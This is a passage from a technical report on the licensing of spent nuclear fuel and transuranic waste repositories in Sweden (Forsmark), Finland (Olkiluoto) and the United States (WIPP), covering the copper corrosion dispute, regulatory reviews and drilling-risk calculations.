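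SKB also reports that simple equations give nearly the same doses as its large computer models. The agreement is good evidence against coding errors and shows that a few well-understood processes control the result. It is weaker evidence that the inputs are correct, since a wrong corrosion rate would make both sets of doses wrong.

### Taking a barrier away on paper

SKB also calculated "what if" cases for failures that it had ruled out. In one, a canister starts with a pinhole that later widens. In another, the pressure of water, clay and ice crushes a canister after 10,000 or 100,000 years. More extreme cases assume that a barrier is missing from the start, either because every canister has a large opening or because so much clay is gone that water flows freely around the copper. The updated analysis adds two cases in which canisters fail early for no stated reason, one with the clay intact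 and one in which it gradually disappears.

Such cases are useful because people don't have to agree on why the copper fails. The calculation of what follows is much the same whether a critic suspects pitting, brittleness or some unknown mechanism.

The safety margin depends on nearly all the canisters staying intact. SKB attributes the small releases to underground conditions that give the vast majority a negligible chance of failing. At roughly 2 µSv per failed canister, the limit would be reached if about seven of the 6,000 canisters, or 0.1%, leaked at the same time in similarly bad positions. That number is only inferred from averages, and most canisters would sit in drier rock and leak less. Even so, a fault shared by all the canisters would matter far more than one canister failing by chance, and the dispute over copper was about a possible shared fault.

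### The peer review of 2012

The Swedish government asked the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency to arrange an outside review of SR-Site before the licensing decision. The review was published as *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012). The agency picked ten specialists, none of whom had worked on the disposal method or safety case for SKB or its Finnish counterpart, Posiva. Over about a year, they sent SKB three rounds of written questions and questioned its staff at a five-day meeting in Stockholm. All contact with SKB went through SSM. SKB and SSM could correct factual errors in the draft but had no say in the conclusions.

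The government asked whether the safety case was "sufficient and credible" for the decision at hand, judged against international practice. The reviewers concluded that it was. They found the arguments generally sound, saw no major omissions, and thought SKB had identified the main problems it still had to solve.

The reviewers' recommendations were mostly about the move from research to industrial production. SKB had spent decades studying copper and clay, and would now have to show that it could make and install thousands of canisters and clay blocks to the same quality. They wanted stronger quality assurance, a fuller programme of tests and monitoring to confirm the assumptions, and a clearer link between the safety analysis and the design and construction. They also expected more research to broaden the scientific evidence for long-term safety.

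The endorsement is narrower than it sounds when quoted alone. The reviewers did not examine the calculations or individual input values in detail, and they left compliance with Swedish rules to SSM. Nobody had yet excavated at repository depth, so some data did not exist. The reviewers were judging an early step in a long process and said repeatedly that open questions were acceptable at that stage if SKB had identified them. The review is good evidence that SR-Site matched the best work of its kind in 2012, but it could not settle a dispute about chemistry that was still going on in the laboratories.

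### Copper in water without oxygen

SKB chose copper because it expected the metal to be almost inert at depth. The oxygen trapped in the tunnels at closure disappears fairly soon, and without oxygen, copper should react with pure water only to a minute extent. The reaction would be

2 Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

so copper can corrode this way only by releasing hydrogen. Standard thermodynamic tables give the reaction an energy cost of about 91 kilojoules per mole at 25 °C. It should therefore stop as soon as the hydrogen reaches a pressure of

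exp(−91,000 ÷ (8.314 × 298)) ≈ 10⁻¹⁶ atmospheres

which is far too little to measure. Lumps of natural copper that have survived underground for many millions of years seem to support this, though each survived under the conditions of its own site.

Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, reported in 1986 that copper in oxygen-free water released measurable hydrogen. Two other groups looked for the hydrogen over the next three years and found none. The dispute resumed in 2007, when Szakálos, Hultquist and Wikmark reported in *Corrosion of Copper by Water* that hydrogen above immersed copper built up to about a thousandth of an atmosphere. Even allowing for the warmer water in their tests, that is billions of times the pressure calculated from thermodynamic tables. They proposed that copper forms a hydrogen-containing product that the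 tables do not include.

In *Water Corrodes Copper* (2009), Hultquist and colleagues described copper they had kept in sealed flasks of water for 15 years. The copper had visibly corroded in a flask with a palladium seal, which lets hydrogen escape, but had stayed bright in one with a platinum seal, which lets almost none through. This difference would be expected if trapped hydrogen stops the reaction, but also if slightly more air had leaked past the palladium seal. There were too few flasks to tell the two explanations apart.

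The experiment is hard to do well because the quantities are tiny. Hydrogen can also come from the steel test vessel or from the copper itself, which absorbs some during manufacture, and traces of oxygen can corrode the copper. To show that water is causing the corrosion, an experimenter has to find both the hydrogen and a matching amount of corroded copper, two copper atoms for each hydrogen molecule.

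### Attempts to repeat the result

Attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. Becker and Hermansson, working for the regulator, SSM, reported in 2011 that they too had measured hydrogen from copper in ultrapure water. Critics of SKB could fairly point out that this result came from the regulator's own research programme, but measuring hydrogen does not by itself establish its source.

SKB then paid for a longer series of tests at Uppsala University, which Ottosson, Boman and colleagues described in *Copper in ultrapure water, a scientific issue under debate* (2017). They treated exceptionally pure copper to drive out most of the dissolved hydrogen, kept it in water for up to 29 months, and then analysed the metal, the water and the gas. They found at most about one atomic layer of oxide on the copper and detected no appreciable hydrogen from corrosion.

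The Uppsala work is the better evidence because the team removed a likely source of stray hydrogen and also looked for corroded copper. SKB's funding is a reason to read it carefully, though not to dismiss it. The result also gives a crude bound on corrosion. Even if copper lost about 0.3 nanometres, the thickness of an oxide layer, every 29 months, it would lose only about a tenth of a millimetre in a million years.

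Theoretical work also weakened the KTH group's claim. Korzhavyi and colleagues looked for the missing compound and reported in 2012 that solid copper hydroxide can exist but is less stable than ordinary copper oxide. This removed an obvious candidate for the reaction product that the claim required, although it cannot rule out every surface reaction.

### Would it matter if the claim were true?

SKB replied that the reaction does not take place to any important extent, and argued that the canisters would survive even if the KTH researchers were right. The second argument is more useful for a safety case because it doesn't depend on the first being correct.

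It works because, on the KTH group's own account, the reaction stops when the hydrogen reaches a thousandth of an atmosphere. After that, copper can corrode only as fast as hydrogen escapes through the clay. The escape per square metre is roughly

D × c ÷ L

where D measures how fast hydrogen diffuses in the clay, c is its concentration at the copper surface, and L is the thickness of the clay. At a thousandth of an atmosphere, water holds about 0.0008 moles of hydrogen per cubic metre. With D at 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second and 35 centimetres of clay, about 7 moles escape per square metre in a million years. That corresponds to 14 moles of copper, or a layer 0.1 millimetres thick, out of 50.

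If the clay has eroded, flowing water removes the hydrogen faster. In the earlier example, 175 litres of water flowed past the canister each year, carrying 0.01 moles of sulphide per cubic metre. The same water could carry away hydrogen at less than a tenth of that concentration, so the disputed reaction would consume about 8 per cent of the exposed copper in the time sulphide took to consume all of it. These are rough calculations with round numbers, but they suggest that SKB was right about the reaction as its discoverers described it.

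The weak point of the diffusion estimate is its assumption that hydrogen accumulates. Some underground microbes live on hydrogen, and some of those turn sulphate into sulphide, which also corrodes copper. If microbes near the canister, or the copper itself, took up hydrogen as fast as it formed, the estimate would no longer apply and the reaction would run at its natural speed. The Uppsala tests suggest that this speed is very low, but they were done in pure water, whereas a canister will lie in warm, salty groundwater next to clay, under radiation and stress.

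SKB has some evidence from more realistic conditions. At its underground laboratory at Äspö, it surrounded heated copper tubes with bentonite and left them for about 20 years. It dug up two of these packages in 2019 and attributed the corrosion mainly to oxygen trapped when the experiment began. Critics thought some of the pits were too deep for that explanation. The initial oxygen also makes the slow corrosion that follows difficult to measure, even in an experiment this long.

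Wallace (2025), in *Rock solid?*, a literature review for Greenpeace Switzerland, still considers the disagreement about copper's corrosion rate unresolved. She also warns that safety assessments may be biased, because companies with an interest in the outcome pay for much of the research and often nobody funds independent checks. The concern about funding is fair, but it also applies to reviews for campaign groups. The evidence now favours SKB on corrosion in pure water. The court was troubled by the harder questions about sulphide, radiation and the combined effects of several processes.

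### Two opinions on the same day

On 23 January 2018, SSM and the Land and Environment Court each advised the government on SKB's application. SSM recommended a licence. SKB's *Swedish Radiation Safety Authority recommends approval of the Spent Fuel Repository* reports that SSM found SKB had the potential to meet the legal requirements for safe disposal. SSM (2018) thought very deep boreholes might have some advantages for radiation safety, but it accepted geological disposal as the right strategy and found that SKB had based its barrier design on the best available technique.

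The court agreed with much of this. It accepted the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental impact statement. It did not accept the evidence on the canister, and it advised the government to allow the repository only if SKB could show that it would be safe in the long term despite uncertainty about

- corrosion in oxygen-free water;
- pitting caused by sulphide;
- cracking under stress in the presence of sulphide;
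- hydrogen making the copper brittle;
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and brittleness.

One of the sulphide questions concerned the "sauna effect", in which a hot canister in dry rock may evaporate the little water that reaches it, so that salt builds up on the copper.

The court also wanted to know who would be responsible for the repository after closure, a question the municipality of Östhammar had raised. Parliament later gave the state final responsibility. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences repeats that the state should hold this responsibility (KVA, 2025).

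SKB's *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* attributes the split between SSM and the court to the different laws they applied. SSM applied the Nuclear Activities Act, under which a licence is the first of several approvals and SKB must update its safety analysis for each of them. The court applied the Environmental Code and had to answer yes or no on the evidence it had. SKB has an interest in presenting the disagreement as procedural, but SSM describes its own role in a similar way. In *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2025* (2026), a review of SKB's research programme, SSM explains that it checks actual compliance step by step after the government has granted a licence.

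Suppose, for illustration, that SSM and the court both put the chance of a serious hidden flaw in the canister at 5 per cent. For the court, saying yes means a 5 per cent chance of approving a flawed repository. If SSM expects its later reviews to catch four out of five such flaws before any fuel goes underground, saying yes carries only a 1 per cent chance that fuel is buried with the flaw undetected. The two can therefore give opposite advice even if they agree about copper.

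The procedural explanation is probably incomplete. SSM and its predecessors had been reviewing SKB's work for more than 25 years, and the regulator had its own research programme and a network of outside experts. The judges heard the case for five weeks in autumn 2017, with SKB's critics arguing directly against the company. Long familiarity helps a regulator tell serious objections from minor ones, but it may also make the regulator too comfortable with the company's way of thinking. A court hears each disputed point without that familiarity, but may give several unresolved questions more weight than their likely effect on the dose deserves. SKB also conceded that it had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister.

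SSM's position also depends on its later reviews having real force, and there is some evidence that they do. In May 2022, SSM refused to approve SKB's safety report for storing more fuel at Clab, the interim store for Swedish spent fuel (SSM, *Prövning av preliminär säkerhetsredovisning för utökad mellanlagring i Clab*, 2022). By 2024, SKB had all the licences for that extension (Regeringskansliet, *Sweden’s Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention*, 2024), so the refusal delayed the project without stopping it. Refusal becomes harder as a company spends more on tunnels and factories. Later reviews are also more useful for resolving some doubts than others. SSM can examine real welds and freshly excavated rock, but there will be no direct observations of copper corroding over 100,000 years when SKB applies to start operating.

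### From the court's doubts to construction

SKB sent the government additional evidence on the canister in 2019, bringing forward work it had planned for its next safety report. SSM reviewed the additions and still recommended approval. Östhammar, which could have vetoed the repository, consented in 2020.

The government announced its approval on 27 January 2022, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Sweden issues permits for spent fuel repository, encapsulation plant* (2022). In effect, it accepted SSM's view that the remaining questions could wait for later steps. The case then went back to SSM and the court, which would set detailed conditions.

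In October 2024 the court that had doubted the canister granted the environmental permit. The government had already decided that the repository was permissible, so the court only had to set the conditions, and it had not necessarily changed its mind about copper. Its order let SKB start work above ground even if someone appealed. SKB began preparing the site in January 2025. In June it signed a contract with the construction company Implenia for the access tunnels and the first parts of the repository.

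SKB still cannot start tunnelling until SSM approves the updated safety report, which SKB submitted in January 2025. SKB's *The review process* describes SSM's review as still in progress, and SSM had announced no approval by October 2026. That month, Finland granted an operating licence for the Olkiluoto repository, which also uses copper canisters (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026).

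Other Swedish approvals could easily be mistaken for the missing one for the spent fuel repository. In November 2024, SSM's *Godkännande av SKB:s preliminära säkerhetsredovisning och beslut om ytterligare villkor* (2024) approved the safety report for the extension of SFR, an underground repository at Forsmark for low- and intermediate-level waste. In March 2026, SSM judged SKB's research programme adequate, and the government approved the programme's continuation in June. SSM stated that this review did not prejudge its decisions on licensed facilities, which include the spent fuel repository.

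If SSM approves the report, SKB will still need permission for trial operation and then for routine operation, with an updated safety analysis each time. SKB expects the repository to be ready in the mid-2030s.

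## Finland's stepwise licensing of the Olkiluoto repository

Finland chose the same KBS-3 design as Sweden and is further along with it. The government granted Posiva an operating licence for Olkiluoto on 22 October 2026, while SKB was still waiting for permission to start tunnelling at Forsmark. Posiva's announcement, *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), describes the licence as the world's first for disposing of spent fuel.

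The licensing followed a timetable that the Finnish government first set in 1983. Posiva had to show more at each step, and the regulator, STUK, deferred some questions to later steps. This approach protects people only if the regulator insists on answers at those later steps.

### Permission in principle and a research tunnel

Before a company can get a licence to build a major nuclear facility, the Finnish government must decide in principle that the project is in line with the overall good of society, and Parliament must confirm the decision. The government approved Posiva's repository in principle in December 2000, and Parliament confirmed the decision in May 2001. According to STUK, the decision fixed the site at Olkiluoto and the depth at between 400 and 700 metres. At this stage, the evidence had to show that the bedrock was favourable in general terms and that no known feature made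 the site unsuitable. Posiva submitted the full safety case later, with its application to build.

The decision also allowed Posiva to dig Onkalo, an underground facility for studying the rock. Posiva intended the tunnels to become part of the repository, so STUK supervised the digging as it would the construction of a nuclear facility. Careless excavation could have damaged rock that will protect the canisters.

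Sources give different dates for the start of construction, depending on whether they include Onkalo. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) puts it 22 years before the licence, in 2004, when work on Onkalo began. Nuclear Engineering International dates the start of work on the disposal facility itself to late 2016, and on the encapsulation plant, where workers will seal the fuel into canisters, to summer 2019.

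Onkalo let Posiva check its description of the site against rock it could see and measure. STUK concluded in 2015 that knowledge of the site had grown significantly and that none of the results counted against the site. It found the evidence on the history of the groundwater's chemistry especially solid. It was less satisfied with the work on earthquakes, because the safety case covers a much longer period than the earthquake records do. It also wanted Posiva to try other models of the rock fractures, some of which might predict a drier repository overall but with a few channels that carry a lot of water. As at Forsmark, a canister beside such a channel would matter more than the average.

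### The construction licence

Posiva applied for a construction licence in December 2012. STUK reported in February 2015 that the facility "can be constructed to be safe", and the government granted the licence that November. STUK had to consider the safety of the plans, the site, security, the control of nuclear material and the expertise of Posiva's staff. It reviewed a complete safety case for the period after closure.

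STUK attached further checks to its approval. It would examine the detailed design before Posiva built or manufactured anything from it. Posiva had to show that it could install the canisters, clay and tunnel filling accurately before it excavated the deposition tunnels. In the first of those tunnels, it had to prove that its rock classification system reliably identified suitable places for canisters. It also had to carry out a development programme on the barriers before the operating licence. Some basic work was still undone, such as making a full-size block of buffer clay by the planned method.

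STUK could approve construction despite such gaps because the construction licence did not allow Posiva to put any fuel underground. In its assessment, STUK repeatedly found the evidence sufficient for that licence and then listed what Posiva had to add before applying for an operating licence. SSM reasoned similarly about Forsmark.

### What Posiva calculated

In Posiva's base scenario, which includes one defective canister, doses over the first 10,000 years were far below the limit of 0.1 mSv a year, and later releases were about one ten-thousandth of the release limits. When Posiva assumed that the barriers performed worse than intended, releases were still about one thousandth of the limits.

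If releases rise in proportion to the number of leaking canisters, 10,000 canisters with the same defect would have to leak to reach the limit. Posiva now plans to bury about 3,300. With weakened barriers, 1,000 leaking canisters would reach the limit, nearly a third of the planned number. This rough calculation assumes that every canister leaks like the one in the model and that the clay and rock behave as the model describes.

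The corresponding estimate for Forsmark was about seven canisters, but it used a stricter limit and a harsher case, in which the clay was gone and water flowed directly past the copper. The difference between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that Olkiluoto is a safer site.

Posiva also looked at unlikely events. In one case, the canister's iron insert corrodes rapidly and the resistance to escaping material suddenly disappears after 15,000 years. Releases in that case were about a tenth of the limits. The rock-movement case gives a dose of up to about 3 mSv a year, and it meets the dose limit only because Posiva is allowed to weight the dose by its probability.

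### A drill through a canister

Posiva's analysis of drilling relies much more on probability. It examined six cases in which a drill hits a canister, the rooms around it, or both, 1,000 years after closure. It used a probability of one in ten million, and the highest expected dose was about 0.003 mSv a year, for the most exposed workers.

Dividing the expected dose by this probability gives the dose if the drill actually hits a canister:

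0.003 mSv ÷ 0.0000001 = 30,000 mSv

This figure is calculated from two numbers that STUK gives, but STUK does not state it. A whole-body dose of 4,000 to 5,000 mSv within a short time kills about half of untreated people, and 30,000 mSv would kill practically anyone. Some of the dose might arrive more slowly, because the Finnish definition of annual dose includes radiation that material inhaled or swallowed that year will deliver in later years, but the exposure would still be extremely dangerous.

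The calculation depends on what the probability refers to, and STUK does not specify a period. The most natural reading is the chance per year that someone hits any canister, which adds up to about one in a thousand over 10,000 years. It could also be read as the chance per year for each canister. The 9,000 tonnes of uranium in the 2012 application would have filled roughly 4,500 canisters, so the yearly chance of hitting one of them would then be about 1 in 2,200, and the dose from a hit would be only about 7 mSv. People would be more likely than not to hit a canister within about 1,500 years. This second reading does not fit Posiva's conclusion that drilling could cause considerable doses but that an accidental hit was very unlikely.

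On the first reading, the unlikely events compare as follows:

| Event | Annual dose if it happens | Expected annual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Water well at the site, after rapid corrosion of a canister insert | about 0.004 mSv | not given |
| Rock movement through a canister after 200 years | up to about 3 mSv | below 0.1 mSv |
| Drill through a canister after 1,000 years | about 30,000 mSv (arithmetic) | about 0.003 mSv |

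STUK's assessment gives nearly the same dose for the well and the drill, 0.004 and 0.003 mSv. Somebody would receive the dose from the well, which is too small to matter, but the figure for the drill is an average of one year in which a worker probably dies and a great many in which nothing happens.

The risk from drilling is still low if the probability is right. A one in ten million chance of death per year is a hundredth of the IAEA's risk limit of about 1 in 100,000. (The usual conversion of 5 in 100,000 per mSv does not work here, because at 30,000 mSv it gives a probability of harm greater than one.) But the expected dose does not show why the risk is low. In the rock-movement case, the barriers and the rock keep the dose to about what people receive from natural sources, even if the probability estimate is wrong. In the drilling case, the drill has already gone through the barriers,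 so compliance depends almost entirely on an estimate of how often people will drill deep holes on Olkiluoto a thousand years from now. If that estimate were about 33 times too low, the expected dose would exceed 0.1 mSv.

There are sensible reasons for a low estimate. Olkiluoto has no particular mineral deposits to attract prospectors, its deep groundwater is too salty for extensive use as drinking water, and the waste is more than 400 metres down. But these reasons assume that people will keep wanting the same things from the ground.

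### Two hundred years of memory

Under the Finnish rule, a safety case must assume that people unaware of the repository could drill into it as early as 200 years after closure. This limits how long the safety case may rely on archives and land registers to keep people away, but it is not a forecast that knowledge of the site will disappear on that date.

Posiva's calculation began at 1,000 years and left out the preceding 800, when the fuel is more dangerous. At 200 years, the fuel still contains three to four times as much americium-241 as at 1,000 years, and about 1 per cent of its original caesium-137, practically none of which remains by year 1,000. Even if an early intrusion caused a dose ten times higher, the expected dose would be only 0.03 mSv, so the omission probably did not affect compliance. But readers of the safety case could not see how bad an intrusion at 200 years, the earliest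 permitted date, would be.

Posiva also did not analyse what would happen if the drillers left radioactive material on the ground or the borehole open. STUK noted these omissions but decided it did not need more analysis at the construction stage, because an accidental hit was so unlikely.

According to World Nuclear News, the operating licence nevertheless requires Posiva to specify and store the essential data on the disposal so that the state can use them after closure. If the records survive, the actual chance of accidental drilling will be lower, but the safety case may not rely on this.

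### The faults STUK found in 2015

STUK's main criticism of the safety case was about how Posiva chose its scenarios. Posiva had looked for sequences of events that could make a canister fail and release radioactive material. STUK wanted Posiva to search more systematically, by starting from the performance targets and working out what would happen if the barriers missed one or more of them. It also wanted more attention to poor workmanship in the other barriers, because the base scenario included a manufacturing defect only in the canister.

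The performance targets were also weak. Most had no measurable criterion, and Posiva had not clearly explained how it arrived at them. A criterion such as a minimum swelling pressure gives the laboratory something to measure and lets modellers decide when to treat the clay as having failed. Without one, modellers cannot search systematically for failures, so the two criticisms are closely connected. STUK acknowledged that it had found it difficult to judge whether the targets were sufficiently justified.

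These faults limit what can be concluded from the factor of 10,000, which is the margin only in the scenarios that Posiva chose. A sequence of failures that Posiva overlooked might have a much smaller margin or none. Posiva's supporting qualitative arguments could not make up for this. STUK thought they could make the case more reliable but were not suitable for reducing the uncertainties in the numbers.

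STUK listed many smaller problems too. Posiva's analysis left out the repository it planned for low- and intermediate-level waste beside the access tunnel, although that repository could alter the groundwater chemistry around the spent fuel. Data in reports from different stages did not always agree, so STUK told the company to "freeze" them earlier next time. Posiva could not completely rule out a nuclear chain reaction in an old canister, though STUK considered one highly unlikely because the analysis made extremely pessimistic assumptions about how the canister would change shape. STUK also asked for more work on copper corrosion, the subject of the Swedish dispute, and complained that Posiva did not always state its position on safety questions or justify its choices.

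STUK had itself made the work harder by reviewing the application against new detailed guides that it published in 2013, after Posiva had applied. Posiva had been allowed to work from drafts, but STUK was still changing them in 2013.

### STUK's own checks

STUK commissioned independent calculations of Posiva's cases, and the results did not differ significantly from Posiva's. This is good evidence that Posiva calculated correctly. But the independent modellers started from Posiva's cases, so they would not have discovered a missing scenario, and STUK trusted the choice of scenarios less than any other part of the safety case.

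STUK also inspected Posiva's organisation and its suppliers, and an advisory committee on nuclear safety gave a separate opinion. Since 2000, STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising the project and assessing the licence applications, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This is equivalent to about ten people working full time for 26 years. A regulator involved for that long can check whether a company has dealt with criticisms made ten years earlier, but it might also come to share the company's assumptions, as may have happened in Sweden.

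Finland will need this expertise after everyone now involved has retired. STUK pointed out in 2015 that the country would have to maintain it for as long as the repository operates, possibly into the 2120s.

### Changed clay and missed deadlines

Posiva applied for an operating licence on 30 December 2021 and asked for it to run from March 2024. STUK decided in May 2022 that it had enough material to start the review. The ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024, the end of 2025 and the end of June 2026. STUK missed the last deadline and published its assessment on 4 August 2026, about two years and seven months after the original deadline.

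Posiva was responsible for much of the delay. In World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*, STUK attributes it to deficient documents, Posiva's changes to the plant during the review, and the extent of the updates these required. STUK had also found that the safety case contained uncertainties whose effects on long-term safety still needed analysis.

Posiva had replaced the clay material in its original plans with a different one, and the most serious remaining question was how the new material would perform. Posiva had still not fully demonstrated this in December 2025. In its press release *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Disposal of spent nuclear fuel can begin when it is known to be safe"), STUK singled this out among the long-term uncertainties.

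Clays differ in how much of the swelling mineral they contain, and therefore in how hard they press against the rock and how easily water can move through them. They also contain different impurities, which can affect the chemistry of the water. Other barriers depend on all of these properties, so Posiva had to work out how replacing one clay with another would affect the whole system.

The criticisms of 2015 are relevant here, although STUK does not make the connection itself. It had asked Posiva to clarify how the safety functions, performance targets and design requirements were related. If those relationships are clear, engineers can test a new clay against the existing criteria and see which parts of the safety case they need to revise. Otherwise, they may have to argue much of the case again.

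The delay is also evidence that the stepwise procedure had some force. By the end of 2025, Posiva had built most of the facility, and its owners had strong reasons to want it in use. STUK still refused to issue an opinion until it had the final analyses. The delay doesn't show whether STUK would have been willing to reject the project altogether, a much harder decision than making Posiva wait.

### The operating licence and the remaining inspection

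In its August 2026 assessment, STUK concluded that the facility met the legal safety requirements and that there was no radiation or nuclear safety obstacle to the government granting a licence. The assessment covered the operation of the plant, the long-term safety of disposal, and whether Posiva's organisation was ready to start.

STUK also proposed conditions, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. They would require Posiva to bring forward its periodic safety assessment, update the long-term safety case, and add to certain plans for the disposal system. STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, said that operation would provide the first practical experience of a repository of this kind, and that Posiva should use it to improve safety where necessary. Under the licence, Posiva has ten years to submit both the assessment and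 the updated safety case, instead of the 15 in the earlier rules.

The conditions leave open how a later safety case could help canisters that are already in place. Posiva plans to bury up to 60 canisters a year once operations are fully established, so several hundred might be underground when the first update is due. Workers could retrieve them, but this would take more effort once the tunnels are full of clay. If the update showed a problem with the clay, Posiva could correct it fairly easily in future tunnels but only at considerable cost in the old ones, so the update is most valuable if it comes early.

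Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that the licence runs until the end of 2070. It covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, less than the 9,000 tonnes in the construction application, which included fuel from a planned reactor that Finland did not build. Posiva would need at least 55 years to bury all 3,300 canisters at 60 a year, so it cannot finish under this licence and will have to apply for an extension or a new one.

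Under section 20 of the Nuclear Energy Act, Posiva may not begin disposal until STUK has inspected the facility and confirmed that everything necessary for safe operation is in place. The inspection had not taken place when World Nuclear News reported on the licence on 23 October 2026. Posiva still had tests to complete, particularly underground, and STUK had to verify the results. In August the company hoped to be ready by the end of the year, but in October it declined to give a detailed schedule.

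### Reviews from abroad

The European Commission examined the project under the Euratom Treaty, which governs nuclear energy in the European Union. It concluded in December 2023 that the repository was not likely to cause significant radioactive contamination or harm to health in another member state. This conclusion is narrower than a finding that the repository will protect the people who live near it.

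The IAEA has also arranged peer reviews of the Finnish system. In 2022, one team of experts examined nuclear and radiation regulation, and another examined the management of radioactive waste and spent fuel. Eight experts from seven countries and five IAEA staff followed up on both reviews in a single visit on 22–28 November 2026. According to STUK's *IAEA:n arvio* (2026), they found significant progress, especially in disposal, decommissioning plans, and regulation.

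The reviewers also repeated some criticisms that Finland had not fully addressed in four years. They wanted a clearer separation between STUK's regulatory work and the operation of the state's radioactive waste store, and they pointed out that some Finnish waste still has no final destination. The full report was due in early 2027.

The IAEA teams in Finland reviewed laws, responsibilities and the national waste programme. They could find all of these in good order even if Posiva had made a mistake about its clay, so their reviews are evidence about the institutions that approved Olkiluoto and only indirectly about the repository. The Swedish government, by contrast, had asked for an international review of SKB's safety case itself.

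### New rules for the next safety case

Posiva's next safety case will probably have to follow different rules, because the Finnish Parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act in 2026 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). The Act makes the licence holder responsible for a facility's safety, forbids the holder to transfer this duty, and requires a reliable demonstration that the facility meets the safety requirements.

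STUK is replacing its own detailed rules to match. *SMB-bedömningsbeskrivning*, STUK's environmental assessment of the planned regulation on long-term safety, explains that most of the technical requirements will stay the same. But the contents of the safety case will become part of the general safety analysis instead of a separate set of documents. STUK considers this closer to international practice and to how it treats other nuclear facilities.

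STUK also intends to replace the long-term release limits with dose limits. Under the release limits, Posiva did not have to justify assumptions about how people will live in the far future. With a dose limit for the whole period, either STUK must prescribe those assumptions or Posiva must justify its own. A single measure would make it easier to compare early and late risks. But the margins of 10,000 and 1,000 from the earlier safety case apply to releases, so Posiva cannot simply reuse them for dose.

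## Certifying the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant against future drilling

In May 1998, while Finland was still settling on Olkiluoto, the United States approved the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a deep repository for a different kind of waste. WIPP lies 655 metres down in a thick bed of salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. DOE runs it, and Congress assigned EPA to decide whether it meets the radiation standards. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998) contains the approval and the reasons for it.

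WIPP takes only transuranic waste from the nuclear weapons programme. This is mostly rags, tools, protective clothing and sludge contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. It gives off far less heat than spent fuel, but the plutonium keeps it hazardous for tens of thousands of years.

DOE relies on creep, the slow flow of salt under pressure, to close the rooms and encase the waste. If nobody disturbs the repository, DOE expects no release in 10,000 years. But WIPP lies in the Delaware Basin, where companies drill for oil and gas and mine potash, a salt used in fertiliser. DOE began its analysis with about 1,200 features, events and processes, and drilling affected the results most. The safety case therefore depends on what happens when somebody drills into the waste.

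### A limit on the total release

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* limits WIPP's total release over 10,000 years, whereas the Finnish limits apply to yearly doses and releases. As under the Finnish release rule, DOE divides each nuclide's release by its limit and adds the ratios to get R.

*Appendix A to Part 191* of the Code of Federal Regulations gives the limits in curies (one curie is 37 billion decays per second). For each unit of waste, the limits are 100 curies each for plutonium-239 and americium-241, 1,000 for caesium-137 and 10,000 for technetium-99. One unit of transuranic waste is the amount containing a million curies of long-lived transuranic nuclides. If a repository with one unit released 20 curies of plutonium-239, 10 of americium-241 and 100 of caesium-137, R would be 0.2 + 0.1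 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Plutonium and americium account for nearly all the long-lived radioactivity at WIPP, so R reaches 1 when about one ten-thousandth of that radioactivity has escaped. The limits rise in proportion to the amount of waste, so a repository with twice as much waste is allowed to release twice as much.

The chance that R exceeds 1 must be below one in ten, and the chance that it exceeds 10 must be below one in a thousand. DOE uses a probability curve to show that the repository meets both limits. To produce the curve, DOE fixes one set of values for the uncertain quantities, such as how fast steel corrodes, and then simulates thousands of futures in which boreholes are drilled at different times and places. Each future gives a value of R, and the curve shows the fraction of futures in which R exceeds any given value. With 10,000 simulated futures, R may exceed 1 in fewer than 1,000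 of them and 10 in fewer than ten.

DOE repeats the calculation with other sets of values, which produces a whole family of curves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it needs enough of them to have a 95 per cent chance that the highest lies above 99 per cent of all possible curves. With independent random draws, n curves are enough if

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which gives at least 299. DOE must display every curve, but only their mean has to meet the limits, with 95 per cent statistical confidence. Some of the curves may therefore cross the limits.

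The release limits also do not require DOE to show what dose a future drilling crew would receive, only how much plutonium the borehole would bring up. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022), the agency's latest decision on the site, explains that the separate limits on individual dose and groundwater do not cover drilling in the distant future.

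### About five boreholes through the waste

Under EPA's rules, DOE estimates the future drilling rate from past drilling. It counts the deep boreholes, meaning those at least as deep as the repository, drilled anywhere in the Delaware Basin in the 100 years before its application. It then assumes that drilling continues at the same average rate for 10,000 years, at random times and places. For the first application, in 1996, the rate was 46.775 deep boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years, or about one for every two square kilometres per century.

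The rooms and passages intended for waste in the 1996 design cover roughly 0.11 square kilometres. DOE may assume that guards prevent drilling for the first 100 years, so the expected number of hits is about

46.775 × 0.11 × 0.99 ≈ 5.1

If the hits are independent, the chance that no borehole ever strikes the waste is e^(−5.1), or about 0.6 per cent. Posiva could base its drilling calculation for Olkiluoto on a probability of 1 in 10 million, but the corresponding chance at WIPP is about 1 in 2,000 a year, so DOE has to show that a hit would release little.

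Some commenters on the certification wanted a higher drilling rate, based on recent years or on the busier land around the site. EPA conceded that current drilling might exceed the 100-year average but considered the average a better guide to the long term. The average responds slowly to a boom. If a basin had no deep wells for 50 years and then 100 new ones a year for the next 50, the average would be 50 a year, and it would reach 100 only after another 50 years at that pace. But no oil field supports drilling for 10,000 years, so assuming the average rate for the whole period is probably pessimistic.

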